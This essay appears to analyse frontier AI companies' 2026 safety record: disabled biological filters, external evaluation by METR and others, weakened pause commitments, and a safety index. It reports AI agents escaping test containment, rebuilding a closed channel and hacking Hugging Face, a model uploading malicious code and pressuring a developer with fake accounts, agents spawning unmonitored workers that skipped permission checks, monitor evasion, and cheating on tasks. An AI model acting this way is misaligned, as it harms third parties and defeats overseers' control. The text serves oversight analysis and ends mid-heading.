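Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report explains how its biological filters came to be off for contractors from May 2025 to April 2026. The filters were off on all the platforms where contractors rate and talk with its models. About 50,000 people had access and produced 133 million exchanges. Mowshowitz, who read the report, gives the same figures.

This happened because traffic from the platforms carried a flag for internal use that turned off both the blocking and the logging, so no reviewer would have seen a dangerous conversation afterward. Suppose a filter stops 95% of dangerous requests and monitoring catches 80% of the rest, leaving 1% undetected. A single flag that disables both would let all of the dangerous requests go undetected.

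Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, often poorly. Anthropic wrote that before April 2026, someone planning an attack could probably have got a job with one of its vendors, for example as a red-teamer.

After finding the gap, the company had Claude Sonnet 5 search everything the contractors had typed. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and another 378 from red-teaming exercises. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random 30 of the red-teaming transcripts. They found a few conversations with possible harmful uses but no clearly concerning misuse.

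The review is good evidence that ordinary contractors did not misuse the models on a large scale. It is weaker evidence about the red-teamers, who could most easily have passed off dangerous questions as part of their work. If five of the 378 red-teaming transcripts had been real attempts to get help with a weapon, a random sample of 30 would have missed all five about two-thirds of the time.

Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised the real-world risk, but it now considered other such gaps more likely. It also corrected its February report, which had overlooked the contractor platforms, and raised its assessment of the risk at that time from very low to low.

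A different failure affected the same vendors in April. A few contractors exploited a flaw to get a key that gave them direct access to Anthropic's models. For about two weeks, they could use Claude Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models, without biological filters. Anthropic learned of the access from an outside tip and cut it off within 90 minutes.

Neither failure required a jailbreak, so a stronger classifier would not have prevented either. A company could find such gaps by regularly testing every route to its models with a harmless request that the filter should block. This takes far less work than building the filter.

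### Tests that outran their containment

The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 had escaped from a cybersecurity test after rebuilding a communication channel that the company had closed. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Mowshowitz writes that models in training had access to what was effectively a shared message board for months, and that OpenAI detected this only after the attack.

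Hacking tests are especially hard to contain because they measure the same skill a model needs to escape. A company has to set up containment before it knows how well the model can hack. It therefore needs a safety margin for containment as well as for capability, with containment strong enough to hold a model much better at hacking than the one it expects to test.

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to begin reviewing its own test transcripts two days later. Mowshowitz reports that models had unintended open internet access 141,006 times during an evaluation and hacked real websites in three incidents. The earliest incident was in April, and nobody noticed it for about three months. In a letter to Anthropic, the office of US Representative Casar objected that nothing in the company's account suggested its own systems would ever have caught the problem.

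In one incident, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public repository of Python software. The model had recognized that this would be a real attack if its environment were real, but then convinced itself that it was still in a simulation. This belief made its behavior worse because it thought nobody could get hurt, whereas evaluators usually worry that a model will behave better when it suspects a test.

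The incidents happened in environments run by outside testers, who were using models with reduced cyber safeguards. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes asking every such organization to commit to a set of best practices. The company also extended its monitoring to most other internal work by its most capable agents.

It had reason to look beyond formal tests. According to Mowshowitz, an employee whose AI use was unmonitored gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Following old instructions, the agent started other agents that skipped permission checks and were also unmonitored. Staff discovered them only because the agent deleted other people's jobs, apparently by accident.

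### Roadmaps with public deadlines

To keep work on safeguards progressing, Anthropic publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap of goals with target dates and reports whether it has met them. The goals are not binding, but the company says it will try not to weaken goals merely because it failed to meet them.

In the roadmap in force in November 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that AI could automate or dramatically accelerate research as soon as early 2027, and it expected to have finished most of its goals by then. When it met the threshold in November, its plans for that point, apart from outside review, stood as follows.

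| Planned safeguard | State in the October 19 roadmap |
|---|---|
| Ambitious security projects | Prototypes finished, with little work on physical security |
| Central records of all critical AI development, analyzed by AI | Due January 1, 2027 |
| Systematic alignment assessments | In use, but Anthropic had retired the goal |
| Internal red-teaming that beats the public bug bounty | Finished almost three months early |

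The red-teaming goal shows the method working well. Anthropic had said in advance that it would compare its own success at finding jailbreaks with that of the hundreds of people in its bug bounty program. It tested its automated system on the same eight questions against three generations of filters, and the system beat the best human entry in 23 of the 24 cases and tied in the other. The system took a day or two, while the bounties had taken weeks or months.

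The security projects had mixed results. One was testing how research would run on isolated networks, though early discussions had made Anthropic doubt that such networks were feasible within one to two years. In May, the company postponed the project's first phase by four and a half months so that staff could work on more basic security improvements. Moving people to more urgent work is a sensible reason to miss a date, but the target for the basic improvements is July 1, 2027, well after the threshold they would help with.

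The alignment goal is the least convincing. Anthropic wrote that it had tested its alignment arguments less extensively than it had intended, then retired the goal while it considered a replacement. It also stopped routinely checking samples of its training data, because the checks had found nothing that existing reviews missed. But Mowshowitz writes that shortly before publishing the August report, Anthropic discovered that filters meant to keep transcripts of deceptive model behavior out of the training data had been misconfigured for several model generations. The routine checks covered a later stage of training, so they may not have been able to find this, in which case their clean results were little evidence about the training data as a whole.

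Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could commit to a minimum number of staff or a minimum budget for its roadmap goals. A company can often explain away a late project, but outsiders could more easily judge whether it had assigned the promised number of people.

### The retreat from unilateral pauses

Anthropic used to describe its policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. The commitment always had an exception, which in 2023 was for an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version of the exception was much broader, and let Anthropic lower its protections if a competitor was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections.

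In February 2026, Version 3 dropped the implied promise to pause. Anthropic argued that the danger to society depends on what all developers do. It said that if one paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused could no longer do safety research on the most capable models. In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies wrote in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) that each company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support international work on tools for slowing down together.

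The argument depends on how much a pause would change what competitors do. Suppose one developer's models create a 3% risk of catastrophe and its rival's create a separate 4% risk, for a total of about 7%. If the first developer stops, the total falls to 4%, unless its absence makes the rival more dangerous. Stopping makes the world less safe only if the rival's risk rises above 7%. Anthropic says only that this kind of outcome is possible, and acknowledges that the situation has not yet arisen.

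Anthropic replaced the old promise with commitments that depend on its competitors. If it has a model that crosses the automated-research threshold and clear evidence that nobody else will have one soon, it will delay development as needed until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained. If all its competitors with such models can make that argument, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs. If a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to do so but won't necessarily delay.

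These conditions will rarely hold. According to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so clear evidence of a long lead would be unusual. The condition about competitors fails if just one of them has weak protections or keeps them secret. In the most likely case, a close race in which some companies are careless, Anthropic has not promised to delay, although it says it would strongly consider it.

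Williams and Freund at first reacted badly to the change. With a promise to pause in place, releasing a dangerous model would have done more damage to Anthropic's reputation, and an actual pause would have been a credible signal to governments. They also feared that other companies would copy the weaker commitments without the new reporting. They became more positive after studying it more closely, partly because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause. They concluded that being honest about this was better than leaving in place a promise the company would not honor, and they valued the Risk Reports and the roadmap.

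Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* is harsher, finding "almost no meaningful commitments at all" about releasing models, because Anthropic judges its own arguments. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, reviewers for the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or eliminated commitments to pause.

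Honesty is a good reason to drop a promise that a company does not intend to keep, but it does not explain why the replacement had to be so weak. Anthropic could have promised a pause of fixed length, such as two months. That would burden the company much less than an open-ended pause and still give its staff and the public a date by which to expect better safeguards.

### Options for a developer that is behind

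A company that lacks adequate safeguards for a model can still give it to people it trusts. Anthropic held back Mythos Preview from general release and provided it through Project Glasswing, a program that uses the model to find security flaws so that people can fix them. It has since offered the same underlying model to the public as Fable, which has strong safeguards, and as Mythos, which organizations in cybersecurity or biomedical research must apply for approval to use. On November 30 Amodei said that Anthropic had paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve.

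A company can also choose not to release a model. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic had no plans to release Model 2 but was not slowing development broadly. Keeping a model private prevents misuse by customers, but it doesn't prevent theft or stop the model from sabotaging the company's own research. Anthropic therefore used Model 2 first in places with better controls.

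Another choice is to release the model with safeguards that block too much, as Anthropic did with Fable 5's first biology filter. Anthropic estimated that waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed the model by weeks or months.

None of these options slows the development of the next model. In September, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) for slowing development so that work on preventing risks could catch up. In the November 30 sequel, he announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company did this to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that the company also moved more than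 100 technical staff from work on capabilities to alignment and other projects.

In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. The effect can be this small because smaller-scale research continues during the delay, so the later training run can use better methods, and because competitors do not stop.

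The delay's value also depends on how much work gets done during it. One hundred people working for six weeks provide about 11 and a half years of labor, which could fix a lot of misconfigured filters and unmonitored agents. But the security improvements that Anthropic expects to finish by July 2027 will probably not be ready by January, so the company may begin training with much of that work unfinished.

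Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research on making models more capable. Amodei proposed that AI companies generally wait 60 to 90 days. The aim is to slow the loop in which each model helps build a better one. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, simulated 14-day and 60-day waits using the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress. The 14-day wait delayed superintelligence by 37 days, and the 60-day wait delayed it by 126 days. The effect is limited because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

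Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the 14-day wait to slowing a car from 90 to 85 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and favors pausing AI research as soon as possible while seeking an international agreement. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, but says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it could not build AI safely.

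If Lifland is right about how much time alignment needs, six weeks and 14 days make almost no difference to that problem. They could still be long enough to check that filters are on and test environments are closed. Many of the failures companies disclosed in 2026 were of this simpler type.

### Open-weight models

The best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, come from Chinese companies and are some months behind the frontier. Once a developer publishes weights, it cannot take them back or monitor how people use them, and users can train away the model's refusals. A filter on a closed model therefore keeps a dangerous ability from the public only until an open model has the same ability. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that US companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.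 A six-week delay uses up an eighth to a quarter of that lead.

Closed models can also help open ones catch up, because other developers can distill them without permission. Anthropic warns that a distilled copy may have the original's dangerous abilities without its safeguards. To make distillation harder, Anthropic shows users less of the model's reasoning, but this also makes it harder for outsiders to see what the model is doing.

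The French developer Mistral told Axios that open weights let businesses build the specific safety controls they need, and that independent scrutiny is a check on a few companies deciding in private what is safe for everyone. This is a good argument about businesses that want to be safe, but it does not address attackers, who will leave the controls out.

A frontier developer's safeguards are still useful when open models are available. Open models have little effect on the risk that a company's most capable internal model will sabotage its research, because that risk depends on the company's own monitoring. Against misuse, safeguards give defenders some months to prepare, and what they can do in that time varies by threat. Engineers can often fix critical software flaws quickly, and The Next Web reports that Project Glasswing found 10,000 of them in one month. Preparing a country for a new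 pathogen usually takes years, so the same amount of time gives much less protection against biological weapons.

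## Letting outside evaluators check a company's claims

Outsiders can check a developer's judgment of its own safeguards only as far as the developer lets them. They may test a model before release, review a written risk report, assess several companies at once, or work inside a company alongside its staff. METR has done all four. Evaluators with deeper access can check more, but they also learn more that the company wants to keep secret, so the terms for publishing their findings matter as much as the access.

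### Testing a model before release

An evaluator who tests a model before release works mainly with the model and depends on the company for background information. METR's *Updates* lists such tests of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and Claude Opus 5.5 in September.

Background information about a model can change what its score means. The company's staff may have a tool that makes the model much more capable, or the company may have trained the model in a way that hides an ability. METR therefore gives companies an "assurance checklist" of assumptions to confirm. It used one with OpenAI for GPT-5 and a similar one with Anthropic. Anthropic had to say, for instance, whether METR was seeing the model's full reasoning or a summary, and whether METR had enough access to match the best performance seen inside the company. METR published the questions but could not publish the answers.

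Some of METR's older agreements also required it to submit evaluation reports for the company's approval. Under such terms, the public can infer very little from the lack of a critical report.

Government institutes also test models. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 used fake accounts to pressure a real developer into approving malicious code during an evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute. The institute published its own account of the incident. Both it and Anthropic found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model tested, but they disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because the models detected that they were being tested. If Anthropic had run the test alone, the public might have heard only one of these explanations.

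### Reviewing a risk report

A reviewer of a risk report sees the company's whole argument, including its claims about monitoring and internal use. METR first reviewed such a report for Anthropic in 2025. Anthropic's report argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed very little risk of sabotage, meaning actions a model takes on its own that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. For example, a model might poison its successors' training data or plant weaknesses in code.

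METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed that the risk was low. Its main disagreement was about hidden reasoning. METR thought Opus 4 could in theory pursue misaligned goals "instinctively", without writing anything down, so people reading its reasoning would see little sign of those goals.

A follow-up question from METR led Anthropic to revise parts of its report. Anthropic had answered on the checklist that its training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure matters because it can teach a model to stop mentioning bad intentions without removing them. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated and found that the pressure may not have been negligible.

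METR had less success checking whether Anthropic's answers were honest. It wanted to interview employees who had not seen those answers, but had interviewed only one by the time it published. That person's account broadly matched the company's. METR also could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much effective compute had grown between models. A review like this can catch honest mistakes, but probably not deliberate deception by the company.

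### Four questions about one report

Under its policy, Anthropic asks outside reviewers whether a report gives adequate information, whether its analysis is rigorous, where they disagree with it, and what they recommend. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) answers all four questions for Claude Opus 4.6.

METR rated Anthropic's information sufficient for all 14 claims where that rating applied, partly because Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions privately. For example, Anthropic had used an automated scan to look for training environments that might reward a model for seeking power. It told METR that the scan had failed on 4% of the environments, and that people who then checked those found nothing more worrying than in the rest. METR downgraded its concern from significant to minor.

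The analysis did worse, with METR finding significant issues in the reasoning behind eight of 15 claims. One of its two major objections was that the evidence about what Opus 4.6 could do on its own was thin and came mainly from a survey of 16 employees. Anthropic reported that none of the 16 thought the model could be made into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. But three had at first said this was likely, and two had said it was already possible. All five changed their answers after the company followed up with them. METR thought the follow-up might have pressured them but could not tell how much.

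METR's main disagreement, however, was over the tests for whether the model had dangerous goals. Opus 4.6 may have recognized many of these tests as artificial, and Anthropic had not studied in depth how that affected its behavior. METR also knew of bad behavior that the tests had missed. On METR's own tasks, it had caught Opus 4.6 cheating in 19 runs, compared with five for Opus 4.5, although it had used different software and checks for the two models.

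METR recommended monitoring nearly all staff use of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, instead of 10%. It suggested using several different AI models for important reviews, so that one model's blind spot, or collusion between copies of it, would do less damage. It also recommended setting aside some alignment tests that nobody may use to improve a model, because a model tuned to pass a test can pass it without behaving better elsewhere.

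Despite these objections, METR agreed or mostly agreed with 14 of the 15 claims, including the conclusion that the risk of catastrophe was very low but not negligible. It was uncertain only about the claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's tests. This uncertainty matters because if the model could hide such goals, tests that found none would be weak evidence that it had none. METR also said it was more confident because the public had already been using the model for weeks without a major incident. Reviewers would not have that evidence for a model used only inside the company.

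Anthropic revised its report after reading METR's draft review, and METR then removed two significant issues and six minor ones from a second version of the review. METR published both versions and recommends the first, which covers the report as METR first received it (METR, 2026). For the 2025 review, most of the corrections came before publication. An earlier draft had six significant and 17 minor issues, while the published version had three significant and nine minor ones. Publishing both versions is better because it shows outsiders how sound the company's reasoning was before anyone corrected it.

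### The October 2026 review

In its next full Risk Report, in August 2026, Anthropic raised its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the report. METR staff reviewed that part of the report in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, describe their review as "relatively lightweight" because they worked only from the internal version of the report. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, writes that METR questioned the methodology but affirmed that the risk was low.

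In the two earlier reviews, METR had similarly accepted the conclusion while criticizing the argument for it. Its agreement is reassuring about those models, but it depended partly on the reviewers' own knowledge. If the risk were higher, a weak argument would be a much stronger reason to withhold agreement.

### Four companies in one assessment

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, and shared private information about how its staff used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, agreed with that company on what private information to disclose, and then wrote the public report.

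METR asked whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. It divided the question into means (what the agents could do), motive (whether they might try) and opportunity (whether safeguards would stop them). It concluded that the agents plausibly had all three needed to start a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one highly robust against security and monitoring. It expected such deployments to become substantially more robust over the following months.

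The July attack on Hugging Face is consistent with that warning. OpenAI's agents coordinated for some time without permission, although they began inside an evaluation.

The companies had no right to approve the public report, which METR considered a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements. They saw a draft a week before publication and could comment on it. But any company could have left silently before approving the use of its private information, so readers can't know whether another one joined and dropped out, perhaps because it disliked what METR had found. Readers would know if METR had to name every company that began the process, though fewer companies might then agree to start.

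METR also disclosed that its need for good relationships with the companies put pressure on its judgment. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment, and it avoided inviting comparisons between the companies. It flagged redactions only when it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. METR says it stands by those conclusions, and the omissions seem minor if it judged relevance well. But readers can't learn from the report which of the four companies had the weakest monitoring.

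### Working inside a company

Outside evaluators working inside a company can look for problems the company doesn't know it has. In March 2026, a METR employee finished three weeks of attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its internal agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. METR and Redwood Research each sent someone to do the same at OpenAI. In October, METR reported that the two evaluators had found several ways for an agent to avoid monitoring, and that OpenAI was not monitoring reinforcement learning runs when testing began. OpenAI now monitors all of these runs for its most capable models.

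Even preparing records for an outsider can expose a mistake. Anthropic searched its cybersecurity tests for cases where models had attacked real systems and found the three incidents described in the previous section. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that, while assembling transcripts for METR in August, staff noticed a set the search had missed. The set contained a fourth incident, from January, three months before the earliest one the company had known about. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

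Anthropic announced on October 15 that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access" (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the team's six members received company equipment and workspace and can use internal tools. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but it can require some redactions.

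Anthropic's arrangement is also a way to meet the public pledge it made by signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies promised to partner with independent auditors or evaluators. A company could "partner" with an evaluator in any of the ways described so far, including a review it can veto, so the pledge's value will depend on the terms each company accepts.

METR published its own principles for risk assessments the day before Anthropic's announcement. They allow METR to say whether a company has used its right to redact, and whether METR's findings depend significantly on the redacted material. Anthropic still removed most of the evidence behind METR's November assessment of how fast the company's research was accelerating, but METR was able to say so and included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

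| METR's work | What METR saw | Company's power over publication | What the company removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage review, October 2025 | Unredacted report, an internal review, written answers, one formal employee interview | Review under a nondisclosure agreement | Nothing |
| Sabotage review, March 2026 | Unredacted report, an internal review, written answers | Redaction and veto | Detail from one minor point |
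| Frontier Risk Report | Internal models, raw reasoning and private information from four companies | Redaction and silent exit, but no approval of the report | Some supporting details |
| Misalignment review, October 2026 | Internal report only | Redaction and veto | Nothing |
| Research acceleration, November 2026 | Extensive internal data and interviews | Redaction, which METR could disclose | Most of the most informative evidence |

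Anthropic removed the most from the study that had the deepest access. Evaluators who have seen only a report have little confidential information to reveal, so a review may have no redactions simply because the reviewers saw little. For the same reason, ending the veto does not guarantee that the public will learn more, though it does prevent a company from suppressing a conclusion it dislikes.

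### Who pays the evaluators

Anthropic says that evaluators should not hold equity in a company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. METR comes fairly close to this standard. It is funded mainly by donations, takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers. However, it uses significant free access to the companies' models for both its research and its evaluations, so a company could make its work harder by restricting that access.

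Accenture, the consulting firm that Anthropic named in September as its first embedded evaluator, is a harder case. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, will test models and their safeguards and assess the models' alignment. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that Anthropic will pay for the work directly and that Accenture already has the largest deployment of Claude Code of any Anthropic customer.

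Accenture may still find real problems, and it has a reputation to protect. But a critical report could jeopardize its evaluation contract and its relationship with an important supplier. Anthropic accepts that the money should come from a pooled fund or from governments, and says it is paying because neither source exists yet. That doesn't make Accenture any less dependent on Anthropic. Anthropic could commit to a fixed budget for several years that it could not cut after a bad report, and Accenture could publish the terms of its contract.

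The firm's knowledge of how businesses use AI helps with testing products but is less obviously relevant to finding hidden goals in a model. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, argued that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. Hugging Face is in early talks with Anthropic about becoming an evaluator, and SecureBio, the biosecurity organization that tested ChatGPT agent, already is one.

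### Too few people

METR lists 27 technical staff, not counting its leadership. If it put six people in each of the four companies in its Frontier Risk Report, it would need 24, which would leave three to build tests or investigate incidents. If each study needed two and a half people, as its assessment of research acceleration did, studying four dangers at four companies at once would take 40 people.

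Outside evaluation is probably limited less by money than by a shortage of people who understand frontier models well enough to notice a misleading answer and who do not already work for a developer. METR announced in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. The $2 billion that Anthropic and Accenture expect to invest could train many more evaluators, but if most of the field ends up at firms that developers pay, independent evaluators will remain scarce.

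In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR denied that it had audited anything or provided meaningful oversight, because some people had assumed it had. Its access has since improved a great deal, but it still chooses a few questions to study at a few companies, so a model or company it has not criticized may be one it has not examined.

### What regulators can demand

A regulator with legal powers can evaluate a company's models without being invited. The Next Web reported in August 2026 that the European Commission could now evaluate general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act, restrict their access to the market, and fine their providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company that refused such an evaluation would risk its European business, whereas it can withdraw from a voluntary assessment without telling anyone outside.

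The Commission's first steps have been cautious. By mid-October it had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models. On December 4, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month, because their agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the law exempts research. If they are right, the Commission could inspect finished products but might not be able to inspect the tests in which several of the year's worst incidents happened.

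Legal powers don't remove the shortage of experts either, and governments and companies rely partly on the same small group of people. METR, for example, has a contract to advise the European AI Office on how to assess the risk of losing control of AI, and gets some of its funding from the UK AI Security Institute.

### Published evidence or a trusted verdict

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, wants outside evaluators to behave more like scientists, forming their own hypotheses about risk and publishing as much of the evidence as possible. People discussing outside evaluators often assume that they will verify a company's claims, but Cotra thinks this puts "the cart before the horse". Companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague to prove or disprove, and scientists have no settled way to measure the risk. If a company says only that its monitoring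 makes sabotage unlikely, for example, an evaluator would first have to decide how much sabotage the monitoring ought to catch.

Publishing the details of an evaluation would help competitors, who have few other ways to learn about one another's methods and need details to copy a safeguard and see whether it works for them. It would also let scientists outside the industry join the debate over safety standards. These scientists would suffer from a catastrophe like everyone else, but they have much less to gain from faster progress than company employees do. Finally, it would let people judge the evaluators. If an evaluator publishes only a verdict, readers can't tell whether the investigation was rigorous or lenient, and a company could hire the most lenient evaluator.

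Cotra's example is METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. It published an appendix on its methods, but not the prompts or code it used. Cotra believes a careful reader can interpret the findings about as well as METR's staff.

The case for confidentiality is strongest when the evidence itself could do harm. Anthropic says some of its information would help malicious actors, and details about compute and training are commercially sensitive. Evaluators who hold such secrets also become targets. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole a key to its accounts for public models in March. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through a part it had exposed by mistake. METR believes no sensitive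 information was taken. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of secrecy. Under its rules, only the researchers directly involved know about unreleased models, and they discuss them by codename. These rules limit leaks, but they also leave fewer colleagues able to check the work.

How much to publish should therefore depend on the subject. Once a company has fixed the specific weaknesses in its monitoring, it loses little by revealing what share of its agents' work it monitors or how often its monitors miss a planted attack, and other companies could use the figures to improve their own systems. But a detailed account of how AI speeds up research could help every developer go faster. Commercial sensitivity alone is a weaker reason for secrecy, because almost any embarrassing fact is commercially sensitive. In the March 2026 review, METR checked the stated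 reason for each of Anthropic's five redactions. It accepted all five but thought that some information from one passage could be made public with little harm to the company. An evaluator allowed to publish such judgments can at least tell readers when a company is hiding more than it needs to.

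## Grading how prepared companies are

METR can study only a few companies closely at a time. An index can cover more because it relies mainly on what companies publish. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) grades nine companies: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, the French company Mistral, and the Chinese companies Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek. The institute publishes new grades about twice a year and hopes the comparison will create "reputational pressure" on companies to improve.

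The index covers much more than preparedness for a catastrophe. Its six domains are risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. A company can gain or lose marks for its privacy rules, its military contracts or its treatment of whistleblowers. The risk assessment and existential safety domains come closest to measuring whether a company could notice a dangerous capability in time and respond to it.

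### How documents become a grade

The institute's staff first choose indicators (37 in the 2026 edition), such as whether a company runs uplift trials. For each indicator, they gather evidence about every company from its system cards, research papers and policies, interviews with its executives, and news reports. They stopped collecting evidence on June 3, 2026. They also sent the companies a 35-question survey, which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered. Sixteen of the questions were about whistleblowing policies, and three were about how companies use their models internally.

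Seven outside experts on AI and its governance then read the evidence. They give each company one letter grade per domain and decide for themselves how much each indicator counts. Each grading sheet describes what deserves an A, B, C, D or F, so reviewers judge companies against a fixed standard rather than against one another. Not every reviewer grades every domain.

The institute converts the letter grades to numbers on the US college scale. An A is 4.0, a B 3.0, a C 2.0, a D 1.0 and an F 0, and a plus or minus changes the value by about 0.3. The institute averages the reviewers' grades in each domain and then averages the six domains. Existential safety therefore counts for one-sixth of the overall score, the same as information sharing.

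### What counts as evidence

For risk assessment, reviewers consider tests that a company has actually run on its current flagship model. Promises do not count. The six indicators are:

- **Dangerous capability evaluations.** The company publishes its methods and results for dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks, automated AI research and deception.
- **Elicitation.** It discloses its methods, such as adding tools or testing a version that does not refuse.
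- **Human uplift trials.** It runs these on the model, ideally without safety filters, and publishes the methods and findings.
- **Independent review of safety evaluations.** Outside experts check the company's own tests and what it concludes from them.
- **External testing before release.** Outsiders test the model themselves. Their access, time, pay and freedom to publish all matter.
- **Bug bounties.** The company pays people to find ways of making the model misbehave. Rewards for ordinary software flaws count for little.

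Whether a test counts as risk assessment depends on how the company uses it. Z.ai reported that its model GLM-5 scored 43.2% on a benchmark for finding software vulnerabilities. The institute's staff noted that this was unrelated to risk assessment, because Z.ai had presented the score only as a sign of the model's ability.

The existential safety domain concerns future systems that could match or exceed human abilities. It has four indicators:

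- **Strategy.** The company has published a detailed plan for keeping such systems under control, including when it would halt development and how it would stop insiders from using them to seize power.
- **Internal monitoring and control.** It watches for misaligned behavior when its own staff use models, or has specific plans to do so at set capability thresholds. A research paper about monitoring does not count unless the company says it is applying the method.
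- **Technical safety research.** It publishes work that could help prevent extreme risks.
- **Support for outside research.** It offers mentoring, money or unusually deep access to its models.

A company can do well on the last two without having any plan of its own.

### Results in 2026 and 2025

The table gives the Summer 2026 results, with those from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) in parentheses.

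| Company | Risk assessment | Existential safety | Overall grade | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (B) | D+ (D) | C+ (C+) | 2.66 (2.67) |
| OpenAI | C+ (B) | D+ (D) | C (C+) | 2.28 (2.31) |
| Google DeepMind | C+ (C+) | D (D) | C (C) | 2.01 (2.08) |
| Meta | D+ (D) | F (F) | D+ (D) | 1.32 (1.10) |
| Z.ai | F (D+) | F (F) | D- (D) | 0.88 (1.12) |
| Alibaba Cloud | F (D) | F (F) | D- (D-) | 0.87 (0.98) |
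| xAI | D- (D) | F (F) | F (D) | 0.65 (1.17) |
| DeepSeek | F (D) | F (F) | F (D) | 0.47 (1.02) |
| Mistral | F (new) | F (new) | F (new) | 0.33 (new) |

The numerical scores are more informative than the letter grades. OpenAI fell from C+ to C because its score dropped by 0.03, and the institute rounds down. The institute also says that OpenAI leads in risk assessment, although all three leaders have a C+.

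Some of the fall in risk assessment grades may come from changes in the models or the panel. Two reviewers left after the winter edition and one joined. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) credited Anthropic with the only human-participant trials of biological risk. In 2026 Anthropic's flagship was Opus 4.7, which had no uplift trial, though its predecessor had one. A company can therefore lose credit by releasing a new model soon after a well-studied one, even if the two are almost equally capable.

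### Why the leaders do worse on existential safety

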